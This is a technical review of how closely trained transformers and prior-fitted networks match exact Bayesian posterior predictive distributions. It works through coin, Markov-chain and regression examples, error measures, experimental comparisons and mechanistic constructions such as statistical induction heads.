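# How closely trained transformers match exact Bayesian prediction

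## The exact Bayesian answer and why training aims at it

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of items and produces an output at each position, using a mechanism called attention to draw on other positions. Large language models are transformers, but much smaller transformers can forecast the next toss of a simulated coin or a missing entry in a table. Researchers often train these smaller networks on synthetic problems. A program picks a hidden quantity at random and generates a short dataset from it, and the network forecasts one more observation. Because the program's author knows how the data are generated, probability theory gives one correct forecast for every dataset, called the Bayesian posterior predictive distribution (PPD).

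A short theorem shows that only the PPD minimizes the usual training loss. Measurements are needed to determine whether a real network of finite size reaches it after finite training.

### The forecast for one coin

Suppose the program draws a coin's bias θ, its probability of heads, uniformly between 0 and 1, and then tosses the coin 33 times. The bias is the latent task, the hidden quantity that generates one dataset. The distribution it is drawn from is the prior, called the training prior when it is used to generate a network's training data. The network receives the first 32 tosses as its context and must predict toss 33. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026), Aswadi, Ma and Wei use a context with 5 heads and 27 tails.

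Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution of θ after those tosses. The rule multiplies the prior density, here 1 everywhere, by the probability of the data under each possible bias, θ⁵(1−θ)²⁷, and rescales the product so that it integrates to one. The result is Beta(6, 28), where Beta(a, b) has density proportional to θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1). It peaks at 5/32 ≈ 0.156 and has a mean of 6/34 ≈ 0.176 and a standard deviation of 0.064. After 32 tosses, the posterior is still wide enough that biases of 0.1 and 0.25 are both plausible.

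A forecast for the next toss has to average over that uncertainty. A coin of bias θ lands heads with probability θ, so the overall probability of heads is the posterior mean of θ, 0.176. With h heads in n tosses, the posterior mean is (h+1)/(n+2). For a general Beta(α, β) prior it is (α+h)/(α+β+n), the form that appears in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026). After three tails in a row, the exact probability of heads is 1/5, while a forecaster who used the raw frequency of heads, zero, would call heads impossible.

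Most prediction problems also have inputs. Write D for the context, now a set of input–output pairs, x for a new input, y for its unknown output and t for the latent task. The PPD is then

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, t) p(t | D) dt,

the forecast under each task, weighted by that task's posterior probability. The exact Bayesian predictor is the rule that outputs this distribution for every D and x. For coins and for some regression problems the integral has a formula. For most priors it needs numerical approximation.

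The exact answer depends on the prior as well as the tosses. One experiment in *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) allows only two biases, 0.2 and 0.8, with equal probability. Five heads in 32 tosses would then favour 0.2 by a factor of 4²², about 18 trillion, and the exact forecast would be 0.200. An output of 0.20 is therefore correct for a network trained on that prior and slightly wrong for one trained on the uniform prior.

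### The log-loss identity

Training scores each forecast by its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Using base-2 logarithms, a forecast of 0.176 for heads has a loss of 2.50 bits if the coin lands heads and 0.28 bits if it lands tails. Training adjusts the network's weights, its numerical parameters, to lower the average loss over a very large number of simulated datasets.

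This procedure gives the network only toss outcomes, never a bias or a PPD, but the PPD can be found by counting those outcomes. If we simulate a million coins under the uniform prior, all 33 possible head counts in the first 32 tosses are equally likely, so about 30,300 coins show exactly 5 heads. These coins have different biases, but we can't tell them apart from those tosses, because the order of heads and tails carries no information about θ. About 5,350 of them, or 6/34, land heads on toss 33. One forecast has to serve the whole group, and the forecast with the lowest average log loss is 6/34.

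The general argument has the same shape. Let q(y | x, D) be the network's forecast. Among all simulated datasets with the same D and x, the outcome y follows the PPD, by construction. Splitting −log q into −log p + log(p/q) and averaging over everything the prior can generate gives

E[−log q(y | x, D)] = E[−log p(y | x, D)] + E[KL(p(· | x, D) ‖ q(· | x, D))].

The left side is the network's expected loss. On the right, E[−log p] is the exact Bayesian predictor's expected loss, which does not depend on the network. The remaining term is an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), with an integral replacing the sum for continuous outcomes. This divergence is the extra expected log loss from forecasting with q when p is correct. It is never negative and is zero only when p and q agree.

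So no predictor that sees the same data can beat the exact one on average, and any predictor that does equally well must match it on practically every dataset the prior can produce. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, prove the identity for any predictor and call the average KL divergence the amortization error. When a network predicts a sequence one item at a time, the identity applies at each position, and the divergences sum to the divergence between the two distributions over whole sequences.

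For the coin, a network that outputs 0.20 where 0.176 is right pays

0.176 × log₂(0.176/0.20) + 0.824 × log₂(0.824/0.80) = −0.03187 + 0.03444 ≈ 0.0026 bits

per forecast, on top of the 0.672 bits that the exact predictor itself expects to lose there. The mistake is about the size of one imaginary toss: 0.20 is the exact forecast for 6 heads in 33. It also barely registers in training. Only one simulated coin in 33 reaches this context, so a network with no other fault would have an amortization error of about 0.00008 bits at toss 33. The pressure towards the exact answer is weak wherever the prior seldom sends data.

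### From meta-learning to prior-fitted networks

Applying this argument to neural networks goes back to a DeepMind paper, *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), on training one network across many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one. In Fortini and colleagues' summary of the result, networks with a memory that minimize log loss on such data learn to implement the PPD. Ortega and colleagues called the data "Bayes-filtered" because each target, given everything before it, already follows the distribution that Bayes' rule would produce. An early experimental check, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), used recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. After full training, their behaviour was virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian optimum.

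A well-trained coin network adapts to its context without changing its weights. It outputs about 0.5 for an empty context and about 0.176 after 5 heads in 32 tosses. Improving predictions from the context alone is called in-context learning. The term is best known from large language models, which pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt.

Statisticians call this saving in computation amortized inference. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) defines it as using earlier solutions, or other computation done in advance, to solve later inference problems faster. Older methods start over with every dataset. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws a long series of samples from the posterior, and variational inference searches a simpler family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) describes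 amortization as replacing that repeated search with a single learned mapping from data to answer, an idea it credits to Gershman and Goodman in 2014.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, turned these ideas into a general method called the prior-data fitted network (PFN). A program samples a task from the prior, samples a dataset from that task, and hides one label. A transformer is trained to predict the hidden label from the rest of the data, and the process repeats with new datasets. The trained network can then make a prediction for a new dataset in a single pass. This method requires only the ability to sample from the prior, whereas MCMC and variational inference need formulas for probability densities. Müller and colleagues also removed the transformer's information about input order, because the exact posterior for independent examples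 doesn't depend on order. They compared the results with exact and approximate references. The approach later led to TabPFN, a widely used predictor for small tables.

A PFN outputs its forecast directly, without producing an explicit posterior over tasks. In *Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted*, Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) contrast this with simulation-based inference, where scientists want the posterior itself, for instance over the parameters of a physics simulator. The training loss for simulation-based inference is almost the same, except that the network predicts the hidden parameter instead of the hidden label. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues train transformers to return such posteriors for common statistical models.

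### What has to hold for a trained network to be Bayesian

The log-loss identity holds for every predictor, including bad ones. Concluding from it that a particular trained network is Bayesian also requires conditions on capacity, data, optimization and the test.

A network has enough capacity if some setting of its weights reproduces the PPD. Müller and colleagues prove that if such a setting exists, the network's output at the minimum of the loss equals the PPD on all data to which the prior gives positive probability. Capacity depends on the form of the output as well as the size of the network. A network whose output is always a bell curve cannot express a forecast with two peaks, however large it is. For continuous outcomes, Müller and colleagues therefore use a bar chart whose bars are equally probable under the prior, and they show that enough bars can approximate any reasonably smooth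 density to any accuracy.

The match also depends on the data, since the identity concerns an expectation over the whole prior, while training minimizes an average over sampled datasets. For synthetic problems, this is the least troubling of the conditions, because the program can generate a fresh batch at every step, as it does in the experiments of Aswadi and colleagues. The network therefore never trains on the same sequence twice and has no repeated sequences to memorize.

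It is harder to guarantee that training finds the best weights. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps, but the loss surface has many valleys, and no theorem guarantees that it reaches the lowest point. Hülskamp and colleagues split the amortization error into three parts. Approximation error is the error that would remain with the best possible weights, estimation error comes from the finite number of training datasets, and optimization error comes from stopping somewhere other than the minimum. They expect the estimation error to shrink in proportion to one over the number of datasets, but they offer no such assurance for the optimization error, which need not fall with a larger model or longer training.

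The test tasks must also follow the training distribution. If they follow a different one, the best predictor is the PPD of that distribution, which the network wasn't trained to approximate. Feder and Urbanke point out that the measured gap between the network and the exact predictor can then be negative. For example, if every test coin has a bias of exactly 0.2, the network that outputs 0.20 in the 5-heads context beats the exact forecast of 0.176 by about 0.0027 bits, because its error happens to put its output at the test coins' bias. This negative gap is not evidence of better inference, and the advantage disappears on coins drawn from the full uniform prior. Context length must match too, since training on sequences of 32 tosses doesn't directly constrain the output after 1,000.

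### Uncertainty about the task and about the weights

The posterior behind the PPD is a distribution over latent tasks. In Bayesian deep learning, "posterior" refers instead to a distribution over a network's weights, which expresses uncertainty about which weights are right.

Suppose someone trains the coin network three times from different random starting points, and the three copies output 0.174, 0.178 and 0.181 for the same 32 tosses. The outputs differ because of uncertainty about the weights. Training on more simulated coins can reduce these differences, and perfect training would remove them. Even perfect training would not change the spread of the posterior, Beta(6, 28), because that spread comes from uncertainty about the coin, and only more tosses of this coin can narrow it.

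Fortini and colleagues therefore say that methods that vary the weights, such as ensembles of separately trained networks, measure something other than the posterior over tasks. Hülskamp and colleagues accept this distinction but object to the claim, which they attribute to Fortini and colleagues, that using such methods is a "category error". They argue that training is itself random, and that disagreement between independently trained copies reveals a part of the amortization error that any analysis of one fixed network will miss. Both positions can be correct, because disagreement between copies can reveal some of this error without replacing the posterior over tasks. It cannot reveal errors that all the copies share.

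The forecast alone does not determine the posterior over tasks either. An output of 0.176 fits Beta(6, 28) and the much narrower Beta(60, 280) equally well. Their forecasts diverge only when more data arrive. One more head raises the forecast to 0.200 under the first and 0.179 under the second. Aswadi and colleagues warn on this basis that networks with different implied beliefs about the task can produce identical predictions.

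### Measuring how close a network comes

Researchers measure closeness to the exact answer in four main ways. The table shows each measure for the network that outputs 0.20 for the coin.

| Measure | What it compares | Value for the coin | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | The two forecasts as whole distributions | 0.0026 bits | Large errors in rare contexts, once averaged |
| Extra log loss | The losses of both predictors on the same outcomes | 0.0026 bits on average | Small gaps, which chance can hide |
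| Squared difference | The two point predictions | 0.00055 | The shape of the forecast, and errors near 0 or 1 |
| Calibration | Stated probabilities and observed frequencies | 20% stated, 17.6% observed | Whether the forecast uses the context |

KL divergence is the natural choice when the PPD is available, because the identity ties it directly to the training loss and it can be computed exactly for a single context. Extra log loss estimates the same quantity from outcomes, so it is noisy. For the coin, it would take roughly 4,300 test tosses in this one context before a gap of 0.0026 bits was two standard errors above zero, even with both predictors scored on the same tosses. Feder and Urbanke also run both predictors on the same test sequences and take the difference within each sequence before averaging, which cancels much of the chance variation.

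Squared difference is common in regression, where papers often compare only the mean predictions. This can miss differences in the rest of the forecast. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two priors for a regression with two coefficients. After one observation, the two posteriors have the same mean, so the squared difference between their mean predictions is zero, but at a suitable new input one prior gives a forecast with a single peak and the other a forecast with two. Squared difference also counts an error of a given size the same whether the correct probability is small or large. An output of 0.001 when the correct probability is 0.0245 has about the same squared error as an output of 0.20 when it is 0.176, but the KL divergence is about 0.080 bits in the first case, thirty times as large as in the second.

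Calibration is the most practical of these measures on real data because it needs no reference predictor. A forecaster is calibrated when events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. The exact Bayesian predictor is calibrated on data from its own prior, but so are much worse forecasters. For example, a forecaster that predicts 0.5 for every toss of every coin is perfectly calibrated under the uniform prior, since half of all tosses land heads. Its loss at toss 33 is still 0.26 bits higher than the exact predictor's, a hundred times the loss caused by the error in the table.

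## Tests against exact answers on sequences and simple regressions

Unlike a calibration check, a direct comparison with the PPD needs a prior simple enough for the exact answer to be computed. The formula for coins fits on one line, but the calculation for sequences with hidden structure can involve hundreds of millions of terms. Small transformers' predictions on those sequences are clearly worse than the exact answer.

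### Early comparisons

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* tested recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks, each with a short formula for the PPD. In one task, each sequence has an unknown mean drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation adds noise of variance 1. After one observation of 2, the exact forecast for the next is a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1.5. The paper measured error by summing the KL divergence from the exact forecast over the 20 observations in a sequence. All training runs converged towards the exact answers, though some positions in the sequence improved before others. Networks without a recurrent memory, which received only a short window of recent observations, did much worse, as expected of networks that lack the capacity to represent the PPD.

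*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) also tested transformers on sequences of bits with a variable memory. After a 1, for example, the next bit might depend on nothing further back, while after a 0 it might depend on three more bits. The latent task is the pattern of dependence and its probabilities, and an algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact forecast by averaging over the possible patterns. On 6,000 test sequences of 256 bits, the largest transformer and the largest LSTM, a type of recurrent network, both matched this algorithm. Smaller networks of both types had higher losses. On sequences of 1,024 bits, four times the training length, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did better.

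Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on the output of random computer programs. No algorithm can compute the ideal forecast for this data, so they could calculate only a loose upper bound on the ideal forecast's loss. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, but that doesn't show how far they were from the optimum.

### Six sources with a computable answer

Feder and Urbanke designed sequences in which an observation in one situation can help predict what comes next in another. All their sources except coins are Markov chains, in which the next token's probabilities depend only on the current token. A row lists the next-token probabilities after a given token. Every sequence has new rows, so a network can learn from training only what the sequences have in common.

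They report losses as regret, the expected extra loss in bits compared with a predictor that has the sequence's true probabilities. The exact Bayesian predictor also has some regret, for example about 0.02 bits after 32 tosses of a coin whose bias has a uniform prior, because the bias is still uncertain. The gap is the network's regret minus the exact predictor's. When the test sequences follow the full training prior, the gap at each position equals the amortization error there.

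Transformers match exact Bayesian prediction most closely on coin tosses. A two-layer network trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases has an average KL divergence from the exact prediction of 0.000012 bits per prediction. An error of that size corresponds to giving heads a probability of 0.178 after 5 heads in 32 tosses, when the exact probability is 0.176. A more informative prior also improves the networks' predictions by almost the same amount as it improves exact predictions. On coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower for a network trained on only those two biases than for the uniform-prior network. The difference between the corresponding exact predictors was 2.290 bits.

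In the product source with a known encoding, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8, and the two numbers change independently. The encoding, which is the table that maps pairs to tokens, is the same in every sequence. A predictor that uses the independence has to estimate 112 free probabilities, while one that treats the tokens as unrelated has to estimate 4,032. The hidden-encoding source has only 16 tokens, because one number in each pair has 2 possible values and the other has 8, but every sequence has its own random encoding.

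Two other sources differ in what their 64 rows share. In the uniform-base source, the rows share only a number called the depth, which controls how uneven they are. At depth 0 every next token is equally likely, and at depth 8 a few tokens have most of the probability. In the shared-base source, the rows also share an unknown popularity ranking of the tokens. Each row is a distorted copy of that ranking, so a transition from any token gives some information about all the other rows. The pooled source picks one of the three 64-token families at random for each sequence, without a label.

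The table gives the gaps in bits per prediction, taking the worse of two training runs where there were two.

| Source | What the context has to reveal | Largest gap, two layers | Largest gap, larger network | Larger network after 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known encoding | Two small transition tables | 0.124 | 0.049 (four layers) | 0.001–0.006 |
| Hidden encoding | Two small tables and the encoding | 0.13 | 0.025 (eight layers) | 0.002 |
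| Uniform base | 64 rows and their depth | 0.087 | 0.041 (four layers) | 0.00003–0.028 |
| Shared base | 64 rows, their depth and the ranking | 0.220 | 0.007 (eight layers) | 0.001–0.004 |
| Pooled | The family and its parameters | 0.020 | 0.008 (four layers) | compared only up to 4 tokens, where it is 0.003–0.005 |

Most of the largest gaps occur at intermediate lengths, between 16 and 256 tokens. A network can therefore be noticeably worse than the exact predictor in the middle of a long sequence and still match it closely at the end.

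For the known encoding, Feder and Urbanke also used the exact regret to predict how many tokens the two-layer network would need before its own regret fell to 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1 bits. They compared token counts on a grid with steps of almost 20%. Six of the twelve predictions were right, and in the other six the network needed one step more, for example 862 tokens instead of the predicted 725. Each difference is within the statistical uncertainty, but all six are in the same direction, as one would expect from a network slightly worse than the optimum.

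The tests for the known-encoding, uniform-base and shared-base sources report results at fixed depths, where small negative gaps can occur, as they can for coins of one fixed bias. One eight-layer shared-base gap was −0.0017 bits. The shared-base reference also contains numerical error. Its posterior covers every possible ranking of 64 tokens, so Feder and Urbanke computed it by MCMC from 16 tokens on, with error bounds of up to 0.0023 bits at 16 tokens and 0.0006 bits at 256 or more. The two-layer gap of 0.220 bits far exceeds these bounds, but differences of a thousandth of a bit between larger networks could be numerical error at the shorter lengths.

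The pooled result is the weakest evidence because the paired comparison stops after four tokens. Over those four predictions, the exact predictor loses a total of 0.176 bits because it has no family label, and the two-layer networks lose 0.209 and 0.212. The exact total eventually rises to between 0.99 and 1.58 bits, so most of the information that distinguishes the families comes later in the sequence.

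### What small networks miss when the encoding is hidden

Suppose the 16 tokens are the letters A to P. In one sequence, A and F might share a second number, so what follows A also helps predict what follows F. In the next sequence, A might share its second number with K instead. A predictor that works out the pairs needs to estimate 58 free probabilities, compared with 240 for one that ignores them.

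The exact predictor averages the forecasts from all 259,459,200 distinct encodings, weighting each forecast by the probability its encoding gives to the sequence so far. To make the forecast for one encoding, it translates the tokens seen so far into two sequences of numbers and predicts the next number in each by counting past transitions. Suppose that, under one encoding, the first number has moved to 2 in 30 of the 50 times it was 1, and the second has moved to 7 in 9 of the 60 times it was 4. When the current token stands for (1, 4), this encoding gives the token for (2, 7) a probability of 31/52 × 10/68 ≈ 0.088. The added counts come from the uniform prior, as they did for the coin.

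Having to infer the encoding adds 27.5 bits to the exact predictor's total regret over 1,024 predictions, close to the theoretical maximum of log₂ 259,459,200 ≈ 27.95. By the end, it predicts almost as well as a predictor that has the encoding from the start, with a regret of 0.0378 bits compared with 0.0373.

Feder and Urbanke tested networks of three sizes on the same 3,840 sequences. The table shows the regret after 1,024 tokens and the gap summed over all predictions, for each of two training runs.

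| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret after 1,024 tokens | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | – | 0.038 | 0 |
| Two layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 / 0.134 | 108 / 105 |
| Two layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 / 0.120 | 100 / 99 |
| Four layers | 6.4 million | 0.109 / 0.075 | 94 / 56 |
| Four layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 / 0.056 | 89 / 37 |
| Eight layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 / 0.040 | 9.6 / 8.5 |

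A Bayesian predictor that treats the 16 tokens as unrelated and estimates a separate row for each has a regret of 0.124 bits after 1,024 tokens. The two-layer networks have about the same regret, which suggests that they learned to count what follows each token but not to work out which tokens share a number. Loss figures alone cannot prove this, because a network that found part of the structure and made other mistakes could have the same regret. Four times as much training lowered the two-layer networks' regret by only about 0.014 bits.

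The two four-layer networks had the same design and the same amount of training, but one ended with a regret of 0.107 bits and the other with 0.056. Since four layers can reach 0.056, at least 0.050 bits of the worse run's regret, nearly half of it, came from training that settled on poor weights rather than from a lack of capacity. The theory gives no guarantee about this optimization error.

With eight layers, the gap at the end of the sequence is about 0.002 bits. It was still shrinking with more training, falling by 0.0033 bits in each run when training doubled from 12.8 to 25.6 million sequences. But 256 tokens into the sequence, the eight-layer networks still have gaps of 0.025 and 0.022 bits, about ten times as large as at the end. Feder and Urbanke suggest that many encodings remain plausible at this point and that the average over them is hardest to imitate here.

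The improvement could come from depth, width or the learning-rate schedule, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The eight-layer networks are also four times as wide as the two-layer ones, have 26 million parameters instead of half a million, and used a different learning-rate schedule. More data alone cannot explain the improvement, because the two-layer networks stayed at 0.120 bits or more with the same 25.6 million sequences.

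*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports that small transformers match exact Bayesian prediction on a related problem, in which they must infer a hidden one-to-one mapping between symbols and each example rules out some possibilities. The paper also covers hidden Markov models, where the observations depend on an unseen changing state. Its main measure is the entropy of each forecast, or how spread out the probabilities are. A 20% chance of heads has the same entropy as an 80% chance, so the paper also compares the full distributions by KL divergence.

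### Unseen tokens and the value of copying

A network that does well on common predictions and badly on rare ones could still have a low average gap. Feder and Urbanke therefore looked separately at two kinds of prediction that the training prior affects in distinctive ways.

When the current token has just appeared for the first time, nothing in the context shows what follows it. In the shared-base source, the other rows still show which tokens are popular. After 64 tokens at depth 1, the exact forecast has a loss 0.799 bits lower than a uniform guess, and an eight-layer network has a loss 0.793 bits lower. In the uniform-base source, the other rows don't help, so the exact forecast gives each of the 64 tokens the same probability. The network trained on that source does nearly the same, with an extra loss of about 0.0005 bits or less.

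The network might instead be using a simple counting rule, which predicts each token according to how often it has appeared. In the uniform-base source this rule is clearly wrong, and at depth 1 it loses 0.337 bits more than the uniform forecast after 64 tokens. In the shared-base source it is often almost as good as the exact predictor, so most of the twelve combinations of depth and length there provide little evidence about which method the network uses. The clearest case is depth 8 after 64 tokens, where the counting rule does worse than the exact predictor by 0.211 ± 0.049 bits and the eight-layer network does worse by 0.012 ± 0.011. Only 57 of the 256 test sequences had a new token at that point, so the test can detect large failures but not small ones.

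The other kind of prediction is copying, where a predictor can raise the probability of B after A if B followed A earlier in the sequence. In the shared-base source, this helps when the depth is positive, because each row then has its own most likely tokens. At depth 0, all rows are identical and the order of the tokens carries no information. But the exact predictor has to infer the depth, so it gives some weight to copying even at depth 0, which makes its predictions slightly worse.

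To measure how much copying improves prediction, Feder and Urbanke trained pairs of four-layer networks that differed only in their training data. One network in each pair received ordinary sequences. The other received the same sequences with all tokens after the first shuffled, so it could learn token frequencies but not transitions. The difference between their losses on ordinary sequences is the gain from using token order. The Bayesian counterpart is the difference in loss between the exact predictor and a version that uses only token frequencies.

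At depth 3, the predicted gain from copying after 64 tokens was 0.262 ± 0.027 bits, and the measured gain was 0.263 ± 0.028. At depth 2, the predicted gain after 32 tokens was 0.062 bits, and the measured gains in the two runs were 0.055 and 0.057. At these depths, the exact gain is positive after one observed token, and the networks' gain is positive after two.

The agreement is poorer at depth 0. Both gains are negative, as they should be, but after 32 tokens the exact predictor loses 0.031 bits by using order, while the networks lose 0.067 and 0.061. The ordinary four-layer networks also have their largest shared-base gaps at depth 0, about 0.03 to 0.04 bits after 64 tokens, so they probably rely too much on order when it has no value. At positive depths, the networks' gains keep growing with longer sequences, reaching 0.57 bits at depth 2 and 0.91 at depth 3 after 1,024 tokens, but we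 can't compare these with a complete exact calculation because none exists beyond 64 tokens.

Feder and Urbanke also tested the networks outside the training prior by permuting the token labels and by changing the source partway through a sequence. They used only synthetic sequences with at most 64 symbols and networks with at most 26 million parameters. Some of the two-layer baseline results come from a single training run, and the shared-base tests use only one value for the steepness of the popularity ranking, taken from the middle of the training range.

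### Regression with a known prior

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained 12-layer transformers on regression problems. The network receives input–output pairs from an unknown function and predicts the output for a new input. Training minimizes squared error, and the ideal output under that loss is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution (PPD).

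In the simplest case the function is linear, with no noise and 20 weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. With fewer than 20 examples, many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and the posterior mean is the shortest of them. For example, if there are two weights and the input (1, 1) gives the output 2, the weights could be any pair that sums to 2. The posterior mean is (1, 1), so the prediction for the input (1, 0) is 1. Once there are as many examples as weights, the examples determine the function and any sensible method gives the same answer, so only shorter contexts test whether the network is Bayesian.

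Panwar and colleagues compared prediction errors at each context length. They also recovered the weights implied by the network's outputs by giving it many new inputs and solving the resulting equations. Both the errors and the weights closely matched the exact answer, including when the prior made some directions of the weight vector much more variable than others, which changes the correct answer for short contexts. For sums of sine and cosine waves, the 12-layer network was close to the exact answer at shorter context lengths, and networks with 18 and 21 layers agreed with it much better.

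Their mixture experiment also requires the network to infer which of two families produced the data. There are ten weights. The first is 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine come from a standard bell curve in both. The exact forecast is

β₁ m₁ + β₂ m₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are the posterior means under each family and β₁ and β₂ are the families' posterior probabilities. Before any examples, both probabilities are 1/2 and the posterior mean of the first weight is 0. Now suppose one example has a first input of 1 and an output of 3, and the squares of its other nine inputs add up to 9. The odds in favour of the first family become e² ≈ 7.4, so β₁ is 0.88 and the mean of the first weight rises to about 2.3. The transformer's errors and implied weights followed this mixture almost exactly at every context length, and did not follow the answer for either family alone.

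This comparison covers only mean predictions. With no examples, the exact mean prediction for the input (1, 0, …, 0) is 0, but the true output is always 3 or −3. The experiment doesn't test whether the network could represent those two outcomes.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) makes a similar comparison for mixtures of regression families with a closed-form answer. The gap between the transformer and the exact predictor shrinks quickly as examples are added and nearly disappears by the third or fourth. The remaining difference is in the shortest contexts, where the prediction depends most on the prior.

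For other priors, Panwar and colleagues had no formula for the posterior mean. For weights that were all either 1 or −1, or that formed a matrix with a simple repeated structure, they approximated it by MCMC on small versions of the problem, with 8 and 16 weights. The transformers came close to these approximations and were sometimes slightly better, which Panwar and colleagues attribute to error in the sampling. When only 3 of 20 weights were non-zero, they compared the network with Lasso, a standard method that favours solutions with few non-zero weights. Lasso does not compute the posterior mean, so agreement with it shows that the network exploits the sparsity, but not that its predictions are Bayesian.

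## How a transformer can compute the prediction

A transformer can match the exact posterior predictive distribution (PPD) without repeating the exact predictor's calculation. It has a fixed number of layers, each with an attention step that takes weighted averages over other positions and a feed-forward step that then transforms the result at each position separately. For simple priors, researchers can write down weights that make these steps produce the PPD, but there is much less evidence that training produces those weights.

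### Counting, then applying the prior

Feder and Urbanke split the exact forecast into two functions. The first reduces the context to sufficient statistics, which are numbers that contain all the context's information about the latent task. For a coin, these are the counts of heads and tails, whatever the prior. The second function turns the counts into a forecast, which depends on the prior. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 4/6 ≈ 0.667, while a prior split equally between biases of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.765. In their account, attention collects the statistics and the feed-forward layers learn the second function.

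An attention average alone doesn't preserve the number of tosses. Three heads in 4 tosses and six heads in 8 tosses both average 0.75, but the forecast under the uniform prior rises from 0.667 to 0.700. A start token at the beginning of every sequence can supply the missing count. If it gets the same attention weight as each toss, its share of the total weight is 1/5 after 4 tosses and 1/9 after 8, so later layers can compute the number of tosses from that share.

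The same scheme works for a Markov chain whose rows have independent uniform priors. Suppose there are d possible tokens, and the current token has appeared k times before, followed by token b m times. The add-one rule gives the exact probability that b comes next, (m+1)/(k+d). For example, if the tokens are A, B and C, and A has been followed by B three times and by C once, the probabilities after the next A are 1/7 for A, 4/7 for B and 2/7 for C.

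Two attention layers can do the counting. In the first, each position copies the identity of the token before it. In the second, the current A attends to the positions where the copied token is A. Those positions hold the letters that followed A, so their average is 3/4 B and 1/4 C. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) calls this a statistical induction head and finds that such heads form in transformers trained on random Markov chains. Early in training, the predictions are uniform. They then follow overall token frequencies, and later switch abruptly to the counts of what followed the current token.

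*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves by construction that the start token can also supply the added counts. In the example, if the start token has three times the attention weight of a match and contributes equally to all three letters, each match has weight 1/7 and the start token has weight 3/7. B then receives 3/7 from its three matches and 1/7 from the start token, for a total of 4/7, as the add-one rule requires. A smaller weight on the start token adds less than one to each count, which suits a prior that favors putting most of the probability on a few next tokens. Trained models with a start token matched the exact predictor for independent priors of this kind.

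Harder sources need more steps. When the encoding is hidden, a network could first count what follows each token, then compare the counts to find which tokens share a number, and then forecast. Feder and Urbanke suggest that these extra steps are why their hidden-encoding source needed a larger network. They also suggest that the second function is hardest to learn at intermediate context lengths, because it is nearly constant for very short contexts and close to the observed frequencies for very long ones. This would explain why the gaps are often largest at intermediate lengths. They call all of this a hypothesis, since they measured losses and did not examine the networks' attention patterns.

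### Gradient descent inside the layers

Regression needs more than counting. In 2022, papers by Akyürek and colleagues and by von Oswald and colleagues showed that a transformer's layers can make point predictions by performing gradient descent on the examples in its context. The network's weights stay fixed, and each layer improves a provisional answer held in the activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer. Later work, also on point predictions, proved that a single attention layer with the best weights for linear regression performs one such step, with some directions rescaled.

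Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, extend the idea to a full forecast for Gaussian process regression. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, defined by a kernel κ(x, x′), the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. With noise of variance σ² on each output, the PPD at a new input x is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ:

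μ = kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹Y

τ = κ(x, x) + σ² − kᵀ(G + σ²I)⁻¹k

Here Y lists the outputs in the context, k lists the kernel values between x and each context input, and G holds the kernel values between all pairs of context inputs. Attention cannot invert a matrix directly, but it can compute weighted sums. The construction therefore starts with an estimate u of zero at every input and repeats the update

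u(xⱼ) ← (1 − ησ²) u(xⱼ) + η Σᵢ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ)(vᵢ − u(xᵢ)),

where η is the step size. If v is the list of outputs Y, the estimate at the new input converges to μ. If v is k, it converges to the last term of τ, the amount by which the context reduces the variance.

In the construction, each token holds an input, its output and three empty slots. The first layer fills one slot with the kernel value between that token's input and the new input. Every later layer updates the other two slots, one for the mean and one for the variance. Attention computes the sum, weighted by kernel values, and a separate linear connection computes the term with σ². After the last layer, μ and τ can be read off the new input's token.

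Suppose there is one context example, with output 1.5. The noise variance is 0.2, the kernel value between the context input and the query input is 0.8, and the kernel value of each input with itself is 1. The exact forecast then has mean 1 and variance 0.667. With a step size of 0.5, the first update gives a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.88, the second gives 0.84 and 0.752, and the fourth gives 0.974 and 0.680. Each update multiplies the remaining error by 0.4.

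The last stage turns the mean μ and variance τ into probabilities for C bins of equal width. The logarithm of a normal density at y is (μ/τ)y − y²/(2τ), up to a term that doesn't depend on y. A small feed-forward network approximates μ/τ and −1/(2τ). A fixed linear layer then computes a score for each bin by multiplying the first by the bin's midpoint and the second by the midpoint squared, and adding the results. The usual final softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one.

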